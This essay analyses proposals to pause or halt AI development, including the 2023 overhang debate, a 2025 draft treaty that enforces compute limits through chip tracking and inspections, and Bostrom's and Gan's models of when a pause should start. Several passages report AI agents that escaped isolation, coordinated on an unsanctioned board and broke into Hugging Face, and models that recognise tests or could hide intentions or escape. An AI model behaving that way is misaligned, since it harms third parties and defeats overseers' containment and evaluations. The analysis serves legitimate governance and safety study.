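Several readers of the essay were unconvinced. Chipmakers also sell to people who play video games and to companies that run existing models, and neither group would stop buying. One reader assumed that during a three-year pause chips would improve 64-fold, methods would improve 64-fold, and companies would become willing to spend eight times as much, for a combined increase of about 32,000-fold. The hardware figure looks much too high, since it assumes three new generations of chips in three years, each four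 times better than the last. Belrose estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which comes to about 2.3-fold in three years. Both feared an overhang, but their hardware estimates differ by a factor of nearly 28.

No developer has since paused long enough to show whether a delay would backfire, but the models of 2025 and 2026 have changed what to expect. If a rule stopped only larger pretraining runs, companies would now use many of their chips for training after pretraining and for computation while models are running, so there would be less room for a jump in capability when the rule ended.

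AI models have also started to help with research on methods, and they could continue it during a pause on training. If they doubled the assumed yearly improvement in methods from threefold to sixfold, the two-year jump would be (3 × 6)², or 324-fold. The reply that fewer people would enter the field is weaker when AI does more of the work.

The overhang argument is therefore a good objection to pausing training alone, and it has become a better one since 2023. It is a much weaker objection to slowing chips, research and training together. Belrose accepted something close to this in later comments, writing that slowing AI in general was more reasonable than the moratorium and harder to argue against, although she still expected some overhang.

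### Feedback from stronger models

Belrose also argued that a pause would damage alignment research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause would leave alignment researchers testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.

Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked mostly on theory. She thought much of this theory had proved useless or misleading. The methods that helped came from work on real language models. One of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It also made the models more useful, and she took this as a sign that alignment and capabilities research can hardly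 be separated.

Researchers in a 2023 pause would have had GPT-4, so the comparison with the years before 2020 is a poor one. Piper called 2023 a golden age for alignment work because models had finally become strong enough for useful experiments on deception and on how to change a model's behaviour. She expected researchers to make a lot of progress in five years with the models they already had. Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate that October, had asked only a handful of alignment researchers, but they told him they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4.

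David Manheim, another participant, complained that Belrose was attacking a proposal he had not made. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power immediately and to make clear that existing laws applied to AI. Researchers could have kept studying stronger models under those rules, so Belrose's argument does not apply to his proposal. It does apply to the six-month letter, though a six-month pause would have done little to hold back research, since OpenAI was not training a stronger model anyway.

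The feedback argument supports a later pause, and Amodei now uses it that way. Such a pause would be difficult because people would have to recognise a dangerous level of ability before a model reached it.

Events have since supported Belrose on the value of stronger models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-4 could not have carried out such an attack, so researchers could not have observed this behavior in it.

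The same incident counts against her belief that alignment was going well. She had also argued that training would probably remove a hidden harmful plan, because the training algorithm acts on everything inside a model. The break-in does not disprove this, since people disagree about what it shows. One commentator quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, from August 2026, thinks such incidents reveal what a malicious user could do with a model, but not that the model wants to cause harm. He compares the evaluations to locking a violent drunk in a liquor store. On that view, the test brought out a narrow weakness in the agents, but their developer had still not removed it.

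Feedback has also become harder to interpret, because models such as OpenAI's Astra can often tell that they are being tested. Belrose's argument depends on each new model being only modestly stronger than the last, so that its mistakes are small enough to learn from. In the Hugging Face case, researchers learned from a mistake that had already harmed another company.

### A pause that never ends

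Barnett's objection was that a temporary pause might become permanent. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that societies would legally delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions. A government might ban AI outright, regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it, or keep extending a short pause. For the last, he cited Germany, which stopped some of its nuclear plants for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident and then phased out nuclear power altogether.

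Barnett thought an extension likely because nobody could prove that a new AI system was safe. Many people fear that an AI might hide its intentions even when researchers examine it closely. If companies had to prove that it was not doing so, Barnett expected that six months would be too short, and he doubted that even decades would be enough. The growing overhang would give governments another reason to hesitate, since they would fear a larger jump the longer they waited.

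The signatories' examples help Barnett's case. They wrote that society had paused other dangerous technologies, and listed human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and eugenics. Barnett counted the restrictions on cloning and heritable gene editing among those that had become indefinite. The list did not include the biologists' moratorium of 1974, which did end.

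Barnett also thought that an indefinite pause would be very hard to maintain. He estimated that in 2023 it cost around $1 million to do a training run of the size that a human-level AI might eventually need, though nobody yet knew how to produce such an AI with it. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, if a worldwide ban made chips ten times as expensive, the price would return to its original level in seven to ten years, even without better methods. He therefore thought that stopping progress for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, which he considered dangerous in itself.

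These two claims are in tension. If governments could not sustain a pause without a police state, and would not accept a police state, the pause would end. Zach Stein-Perlman argued roughly this in the debate, saying that people and governments would almost certainly prefer to give up the pause. Alexander agreed that international treaties usually fail because countries do not sign them or they do not work. He was less confident about ordinary regulation, since California had stopped most house-building without a police state, which people a century earlier might have thought impossible.

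Manheim instead wanted restrictions on dangerous AI to last indefinitely, with regulators approving particular systems once experts judged them safe. This avoids an all-or-nothing decision to end the pause, though the experts still need a safety test they can trust. Yudkowsky had also asked for an indefinite pause. Barnett's argument works best against people who want a short pause but also demand something close to proof of safety.

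A pause could end on a less strict condition. The biologists resumed their work once they had agreed on containment, and AI training could likewise resume once developers had put specified security measures, monitoring and outside checks in place. Companies could meet this condition in a known amount of time, but people who think that a superhuman AI could escape any containment would not accept it.

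Events since 2023 have supported Barnett's prediction that calls for restriction would grow stronger as AI improved. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures and sets no end date for the ban. There is less evidence for Barnett's fear about the outcome, because no government has imposed such a ban and nobody knows whether it would last.

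The models of 2026 have made the problem of proof more concrete, since a pause that depends on tests they can recognise could last too long or end by mistake. Both halves of Barnett's argument still appear together in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, where antra, a critic of pausing, argues that politics would make a pause virtually impossible to lift, and also that nobody could regulate the training of new models for more than three or four years before someone defected.

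## What an enforceable halt would require: the proposals of 2025

The 2023 letter asked companies to wait six months, but in 2025 campaigners asked that nobody build superintelligence until it was safe. The Future of Life Institute made this request in a one-sentence statement on 22 October (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). That year, two groups of researchers also proposed ways governments might enforce a halt. Their plans depend on finding and monitoring AI chips, which gets harder as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

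### A ban on superintelligence

The ban on developing superintelligence would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers would build it "safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

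The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition has been met. On the second condition, the institute published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development. The institute's Max Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that conclusion, because the other 95% presumably includes people who had no opinion or who wanted a regulated race.

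The ban's scope was also unclear. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's introduction defines it more strictly, as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A model could meet the first definition well before the second. Signatories also disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban.

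Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, thought the signatories had avoided the hard part. Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball thought any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcement would take a global organisation with almost unchecked power. Ball also could not see how research would continue under a ban that lasted until someone had proved superintelligence safe. Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

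Tegmark is right that people can agree on a goal before they agree on a method. But Ball's answer matters for enforcement, because nobody can check before training a model whether it will be superintelligent, the way an inspector can check a child's age. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% but considers most proposals for governing it premature.

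Zvi, who signed, pointed out that if superintelligence is as far off as many critics believe, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect companies for years. In that case, the ban would require little sacrifice at first and would start to matter only near the dangerous step.

### The draft agreement

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so governments would instead treat any unauthorised training above certain limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

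The limits are measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Countries would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. A developer planning a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would submit its code and data beforehand, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

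People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. Further training of these models would have a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The proposal favors limits on what a model can do, but uses compute limits because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

To enforce the limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. The agreement covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so someone with a smaller cluster could not easily break the ban.

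Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and move them to declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Governments would register the location, type and number of the chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Even broken chips would count until officials had overseen their destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips.

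Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the work an operator had declared. They could also require slow cables between chips. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one, so slow cables would let people use AI but not train it. If no method gave enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

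The agreement would also restrict research. Scientists could still work on AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease, but they could not look for much better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many small sites, or designs for more efficient AI chips. These limits would prevent most of the overhang that worried critics of the 2023 letter.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other members. A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the inspected country would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours. The council could order up to 20 of these inspections a year in each country, but all its members would have to agree to each one, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. The proposal anticipates that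 both would also rely on their intelligence agencies, which might detect a violation that inspectors never got to see.

Punishments would start with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks or air strikes on data centres. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against a country that took such action within the rules. The proposal cites the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Like the strikes that readers cited in defence of Yudkowsky's 2023 plan, these were attacks on a country without nuclear weapons. A promise not to retaliate would probably not survive an attack on China or the United States.

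The agreement has no end date. The proposal suggests lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and once there are strong controls on misuse. It says this could take decades. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other countries could hardly force the United States or China to give these up, so the agreement would last only as long as both wanted it.

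### Why a limit on computation wears out

As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount falls to a third each year. If methods improve by a factor *m* every year, then after *t* years a developer who stays within a limit *L* can build a model that would once have taken *L* × *m*<sup>*t*</sup> operations. To keep the permitted level of ability the same, governments would have to cut the limit to *L* / *m*<sup>*t*</sup>, and shrink the largest unmonitored cluster by the same factor. For the agreement's figures and a threefold yearly improvement, this gives:

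| Years after the start | What 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is worth, at the original methods | Limit that keeps ability constant | Largest unmonitored cluster | Time for 16 H100s to match the original limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 16 H100s | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 5.3 H100s | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 1.8 H100s | 81 days |
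| 3 | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 0.6 H100s | 27 days |

After one year, a company could legally train a model as good as DeepSeek-V3. After three years, inspectors would have to track individual chips.

Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 H100s are fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult. Under the agreement they propose, countries would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s, but inspectors would not reach clusters of that size until the second year. By then, clusters of two to five chips would matter as much as clusters of 16 did at the start.

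Such clusters would also become affordable for many hobbyists. After two and a half years of threefold annual improvement, a single H100 could do what 16 did at first. If the price of computing power halved over the same period, as Nora Belrose estimated in the 2023 debate, the cost of a cluster at the boundary would fall from about $500,000 to about $16,000.

The table shows how fast the safety margin shrinks, but not when the danger begins, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take. Suppose it would take 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with the methods of 2025, a thousand times the limit. If methods improved threefold each year, such a model would come within the limit after a little over six years. But according to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), estimates of the yearly improvement run from threefold to sixtyfold, and at sixtyfold it would take about 20 months.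 (Peter Barnett co-wrote the draft agreement and is not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate.) Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold on its own.

The proposal would restrict research for this reason, though it calls doing so "normally a bad idea". The restriction would be unnecessary if limiting computation were enough to slow the improvement of methods, but the evidence on that conflicts. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading models. He estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with only eight H100s.

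*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives more reason to think a limit would help. It attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. If so, people with small clusters gain much less than threefold a year from better algorithms.

These findings are compatible, since half of the improvements may account for far less than half of the gain. If the true rate for small clusters were one and a half times a year, the largest unmonitored cluster would shrink to about five H100s after three years instead of less than one, and the agreement would last longer than feared. But a government could not safely count on the slower rate, because the estimate for 2017 to 2023 relies on extrapolation and both papers study pretraining, while much recent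 progress has come from later stages.

It is unclear whether anyone could enforce the research ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they worked, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. A secret project that hired many of them would probably be discovered. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI, which would be much harder to detect.

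It is also hard to say which research the ban covers. The ban is meant to allow AI for specific uses, but a cheaper way to train a medical model might also work for a general one.

### The pause button

An earlier plan from 2025 leaves research alone and relies much more on controlling chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Compute Pause Button that combines technical controls inside chips, records of where chips are and who uses them, and laws that give governments the authority to act. The paper compares these to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if any one is missing.

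The simplest technical control is a licence. Each chip would count its operations and stop, or slow sharply, when it had used up its licensed quota. The owner would then need a new licence from a regulator, which could pause training by refusing to issue any. This would work even for chips with no internet connection.

Governments would track each chip from owner to owner, require chipmakers to report what they produce and sell, and make cloud companies check their customers' identities, as banks do. Their legal powers would include export controls and quotas on chip production.

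Unlike the draft agreement, this plan would let a regulator start or end a pause without sending inspectors to every site. Chipmakers could add licences to existing chips within about a year by updating their built-in software, though a skilled owner could get around them. A secure version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor to monitor it, but this hardware does not exist yet and needs several more years of research.

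Al Ramiah and colleagues also cite a forecast that companies could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, so the strongest tool in their proposal might arrive too late. Scher and colleagues expect secure controls on chips to take two to five years, so their plan starts with human inspectors.

Al Ramiah and colleagues know that better methods will make any fixed limit obsolete. They propose that a panel of experts regularly lower the limit, based on tests of what new models can do with a given amount of computation. The panel could keep the legal limit up to date, but it could not make small clusters easier to find. Without restrictions on research, methods would keep improving at the full rate, and the clusters inspectors have to find would shrink as quickly as the table shows.

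Developers could also split a large training run into many small ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered limiting the connections between chips to prevent this, but they acknowledge that such limits are becoming less effective. Researchers at Google DeepMind had shown that developers could train large models with about a hundredth of the data exchange previously needed. The same finding is a problem for the slow cables in the draft agreement.

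### Objections to the agreement

Scher and colleagues admit that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They think that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough. That may be too optimistic, because a leader could accept the 10% figure and still carry on for fear that the other side would cheat. Scher and colleagues therefore also describe a gradual route that starts with hotlines, shared information about data centres and advance notice of large training runs. This seems more realistic, but methods would keep improving and the number of chips would keep growing during the early stages.

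The paper argues that even if such an agreement helped authoritarian governments, the alternative would be worse, because whoever builds an obedient superintelligence first, perhaps a handful of people at one company, might gain power that nobody could challenge. This is a serious point, but it does not answer Ball's objection.

Under the draft, the two governments on the council would control access to AI chips worldwide, see all the information that inspectors collect, and amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. No third country could check the two together, though each could check the other. The proposal suggests multilateral controls and narrow legal powers as safeguards, which would be more credible if the council started with more than two members.

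Another objection is that a short pause might be enough, because AI models could soon do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues call this a gamble. The first models able to do this research might not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to trust the models' work, or find a way to get useful work from models they did not trust.

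These are good reasons not to depend on automated research, but they don't show that a halt has to last for decades. The paper says that five years might reduce the risk substantially. It favors an agreement that permits a long halt because leaders could always shorten it. Shortening it might be harder than the paper suggests, because two governments would both have to agree to relax the rules.

### Whether waiting makes a halt harder

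Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* responds to people who would rather pause later by arguing that governments have to halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous model. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors can look for large data centres before a dangerous model exists, but afterwards they would have to look for copies of a file of about one terabyte. Developers make many copies of a model during ordinary training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that all of them have been deleted.

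Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor. The draft agreement of August 2025 would let people keep using all existing models, on the assumption that these could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption has already weakened, because by May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. A government that adopted the agreement now would have to consider whether it also needed to monitor how people use existing models.

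Other changes are gradually making enforcement harder. Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China. Someone who gathered 1,000 of these in a hidden data centre could reach the agreement's limit in 12 days. Companies also have more and more money to spend on lobbying, and more people are coming to depend on AI at work and in daily life.

However, fear may make governments more willing to act. Barnett thinks leaders would refuse intrusive inspections today but might accept them to avoid a race to catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by letting each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Job losses and the misuse of AI might also turn the public against further development.

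The target of a ban is less likely to become clearer. Barnett says nobody can measure whether a model could start a chain of ever more capable successors. Governments might not learn that they had passed the point of no return until afterwards.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to stop AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse. He considers better methods and the creation of dangerous models almost impossible to reverse, but thinks companies' political influence and countries' refusal of inspections are reversible. These are the judgements of someone who helped write the agreement, but the difference he describes is real, because a government can change its policy within weeks, while researchers cannot unlearn a cheaper way to train a model.

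The longer governments waited, therefore, the harder a halt would be to enforce and the easier it would be to agree on. Barnett proposes preparing early and deciding later whether to halt. Governments would track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip production in a few countries, pay for research on monitoring, and make companies report their progress in automating AI research. None of this would stop any training, and he expects the costs to be relatively small. These preparations would help only if governments then decided to halt before the dangerous model existed, and he knows of no reliable sign of when to do so.

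## When a pause should begin: the calculations of 2026

Governments that prepare for a halt still have to decide when to start it, and two researchers have tried to calculate the best time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) concluded that developers should usually move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before releasing it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) found that a pause can start too early as well as too late. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) also calculated how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause. All three papers depend on numbers that nobody has measured, especially how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous.

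### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation, whereas opponents of superintelligence often compare building it to Russian roulette. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease eventually will. A better surgeon may become available, but the patient may die first. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing if all goes well.

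He counts only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average. That is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below about 97%. This threshold is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

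These figures compare launching now with never launching. People who can choose a date have to weigh the safety they gain by waiting against the deaths that occur in the meantime. Let *P* be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let *a* be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *b* the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Bostrom's formula then amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

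*P* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *r*)

If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the right-hand side is about 19%. The formula then gives a wait of eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and more than nine years from 50%. Faster research shortens long waits because the risk falls sooner. Very slow research also makes an early launch the better choice, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If safety research made no progress, the best choice under the formula would be to launch immediately, even at a 95% risk.

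### Moving fast and pausing at the end

Bostrom then divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI) that they could deploy. He does not define AGI precisely, but human-level AI is close enough here. Phase 2 is any deliberate delay between that point and large-scale deployment.

During phase 1, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. From the start of phase 2, they can test the real system in confinement, change it, and use it to help with their own work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

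*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a scenario in which AGI is available immediately. Safety work is then assumed to remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The best pauses below come from one row of the paper's tables, and the remaining risk is calculated from the assumed rates.

| Risk if launched at once | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
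|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pause | none | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Risk left at launch | 1% | 3.5% | 10% | 26% | 32% | 38% | 40% |

For these results Bostrom also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, that people discount the future by 3% a year, and that each additional year of life is worth a little less than the one before.

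Every pause in the row ends exactly when the assumed progress slows down. The shortest lasts 3.6 months because Bostrom assumed the first burst of progress would last that long. If progress during the five-year stage were 10% a year instead of 5%, the best pause for a 50% risk would be 4.1 years instead of 1.3. The table is therefore better evidence for a general rule, that people should wait while safety research is going quickly, than for any particular number of months.

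The same rule explains why many of Bostrom's settings favour hurrying through phase 1 and then pausing before launch. A year of delay leads to roughly the same number of deaths whenever it comes, but it reduces the risk most just after AGI exists. In another scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work removes only 5% of the risk each year until then. If developers could have AGI at once and the risk today were 20% or 50%, they would do best to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. At 80%, they would do best to launch 2.2 years behind schedule.

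His calculation compares a late pause with no pause, and a fast approach with an ordinary one. It does not test an early pause, however, because he lets developers shorten phase 1 but not lengthen it.

The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous the world is during it. If death rates doubled once AGI existed, for example because of new weapons, the best pause for a 20% risk in the first scenario would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If medicine instead cut deaths to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause for an 80% risk would rise from 6.3 years to 18.

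Developers might also let test results decide when the pause ends. Bostrom imagines tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe would pass four times out of five. In the first scenario, when nobody knows the true risk, such tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. The gain is small because the tests are weak. It would be smaller if dangerous systems could recognise a test and behave well during it, as OpenAI's Astra might.

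### Whose lives count

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out everyone who has not yet been born, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the value of future generations. Bostrom says that he left a perspective that counts them for later work, and that his results do not by themselves support any policy. Haggstrom replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which half to publish first, since policymakers may act on it.

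The omission greatly changes the length of the wait. If the only aim were for humanity to survive, deaths from old age would no longer count against waiting, and the only reason not to wait would be the chance that something else destroyed humanity first. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that safety research again removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year. It would then be best to wait until the AI risk had fallen from 20% to just under 1%, which would take 29 years instead of eight months.

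Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had found a similar contrast. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he expected selfish people to accept a much higher one.

Haggstrom also thinks Bostrom misjudges what living people want. He doubts the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families, but he argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents'. That argument covers only relatives who are already alive and leaves out any wish for humanity to continue.

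A related weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient consents to an operation, whereas a few developers or officials would launch superintelligence on everyone's behalf. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first, and Bostrom does not discuss consent.

These are strong objections to launching soon, but weaker ones to starting the pause late. Someone who cared about future generations would want a much longer pause than Bostrom does. They might still want most of it to come after AGI existed, if they agreed that safety research would go fastest then. When the pause should start depends on this safety windfall more than on whose lives count, which mainly affects how long the pause should last.

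### Pausing now or near human level

Bostrom's plan works only if developers can stop once they have AGI. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its own lead, since such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he admits that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. If the United States and China were level, he thinks they might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

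People on online forums who argue for an immediate pause think such a late agreement would be much harder to reach. As AI approaches human level, it becomes more valuable to companies and armies, so everyone has more reason to refuse a pause or to cheat, including by doing secret research. Such research may also become easier to hide, since a developer with human-level AI would need to recruit fewer researchers.

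They also argue that a first pause would make a second one easier. Governments would already have inspectors and agreed procedures, and companies would have seen that work can resume. A short pause now could therefore be useful even if researchers learned little about alignment during it.

Bostrom, by contrast, warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If calls for a pause go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, the people who made them could also lose credibility. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 is mildly encouraging, since it led to rules and a committee, but the biologists never had to ask for a second one. Bostrom's worry was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now, because GPT-4 could do little harm, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 could clearly do more.

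The best reason to delay a pause is that more capable AI could help with safety work, which would multiply the number of researchers. But a model that can do alignment research can probably also do the research that produces a stronger model. Its developer would have to use it heavily for the first purpose and keep it from the second, while rivals might be doing the opposite. If models become dangerous soon after they become useful for safety work, a pause planned for the time in between could easily come too late.

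Bostrom's main calculation assumes that an AI system can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it. But a system that already works could escape, be stolen or cause damage during internal use. These risks would make a late pause more dangerous than his tables suggest, and Gan's calculations include them.

### Three checks on a starting date

Gan models the period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top human experts at virtually everything. In the model, a regulator has promised that the danger in any month will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive so late that a rival could overtake.

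The main numbers come from an example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, the period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rival would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. Gan stresses that these numbers are judgements, not estimates.

The checks use the following symbols:

- *t* is the month in which the pause starts, and *δ* (delta) is its length in months.
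- *L* is the lead, the number of months the regulator can afford to lose. Here it is 12.
- *F* is the capability of the best model, from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end.
- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to it halves the danger.
- *λ*(*t*) (lambda) is the hazard in month *t* at full speed, meaning the rate per month at which a catastrophe would occur. *c* is the ceiling on it.
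- *w*(*t*) is the hazard of standing still, with the current model in use and nobody building a stronger one.
- *m*(*t*) is the safety knowledge that one month of the pause adds.
- *u* is a later point on the original full-speed schedule, and *R*(*t*, *u*) is the fraction of the knowledge gained in the pause that is still useful there.

The hazard has two parts. Let *h* be the danger of having a model of a given capability in use for a month, *k* the danger of each step to a stronger model, and *v* the speed of development. Safety knowledge reduces both parts equally, so

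*λ* = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>

During a pause the speed is zero, which leaves *w* = *h* × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>.

**The pause must start before any violation.** A pause cannot undo risks people have already taken, so *λ* must have stayed at or below *c* in every month up to *t*. The hazard during the pause must also stay within the ceiling. It is highest on the first day and falls as knowledge grows, so *w*(*t*) ≤ *c* is enough. This follows from the limit on *λ* in earlier months unless the pause begins at the very start of the period.

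**Last long enough.** After the pause, the developer follows the original schedule *δ* months late. At point *u* it has *m*(*t*) × *δ* × *R*(*t*, *u*) more useful safety knowledge than it would have had, so the hazard there is

*λ*(*u*) × *e*<sup>−*m*(*t*) × *δ* × *R*(*t*, *u*)</sup>

This has to be no more than *c*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ ln(*λ*(*u*) / *c*) / (*m*(*t*) × *R*(*t*, *u*))

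The condition must hold at every later point where the original hazard would exceed the ceiling. The shortest pause that works is therefore the largest value on the right-hand side, which Gan calls *δ<sub>c</sub>*(*t*).

The pause delays every later stage by *δ* months, so finishing within the lead requires *δ* ≤ *L*. A suitable pause exists only if *δ<sub>c</sub>*(*t*) ≤ *L*.

### Why an immediate pause fails, and why waiting may not help

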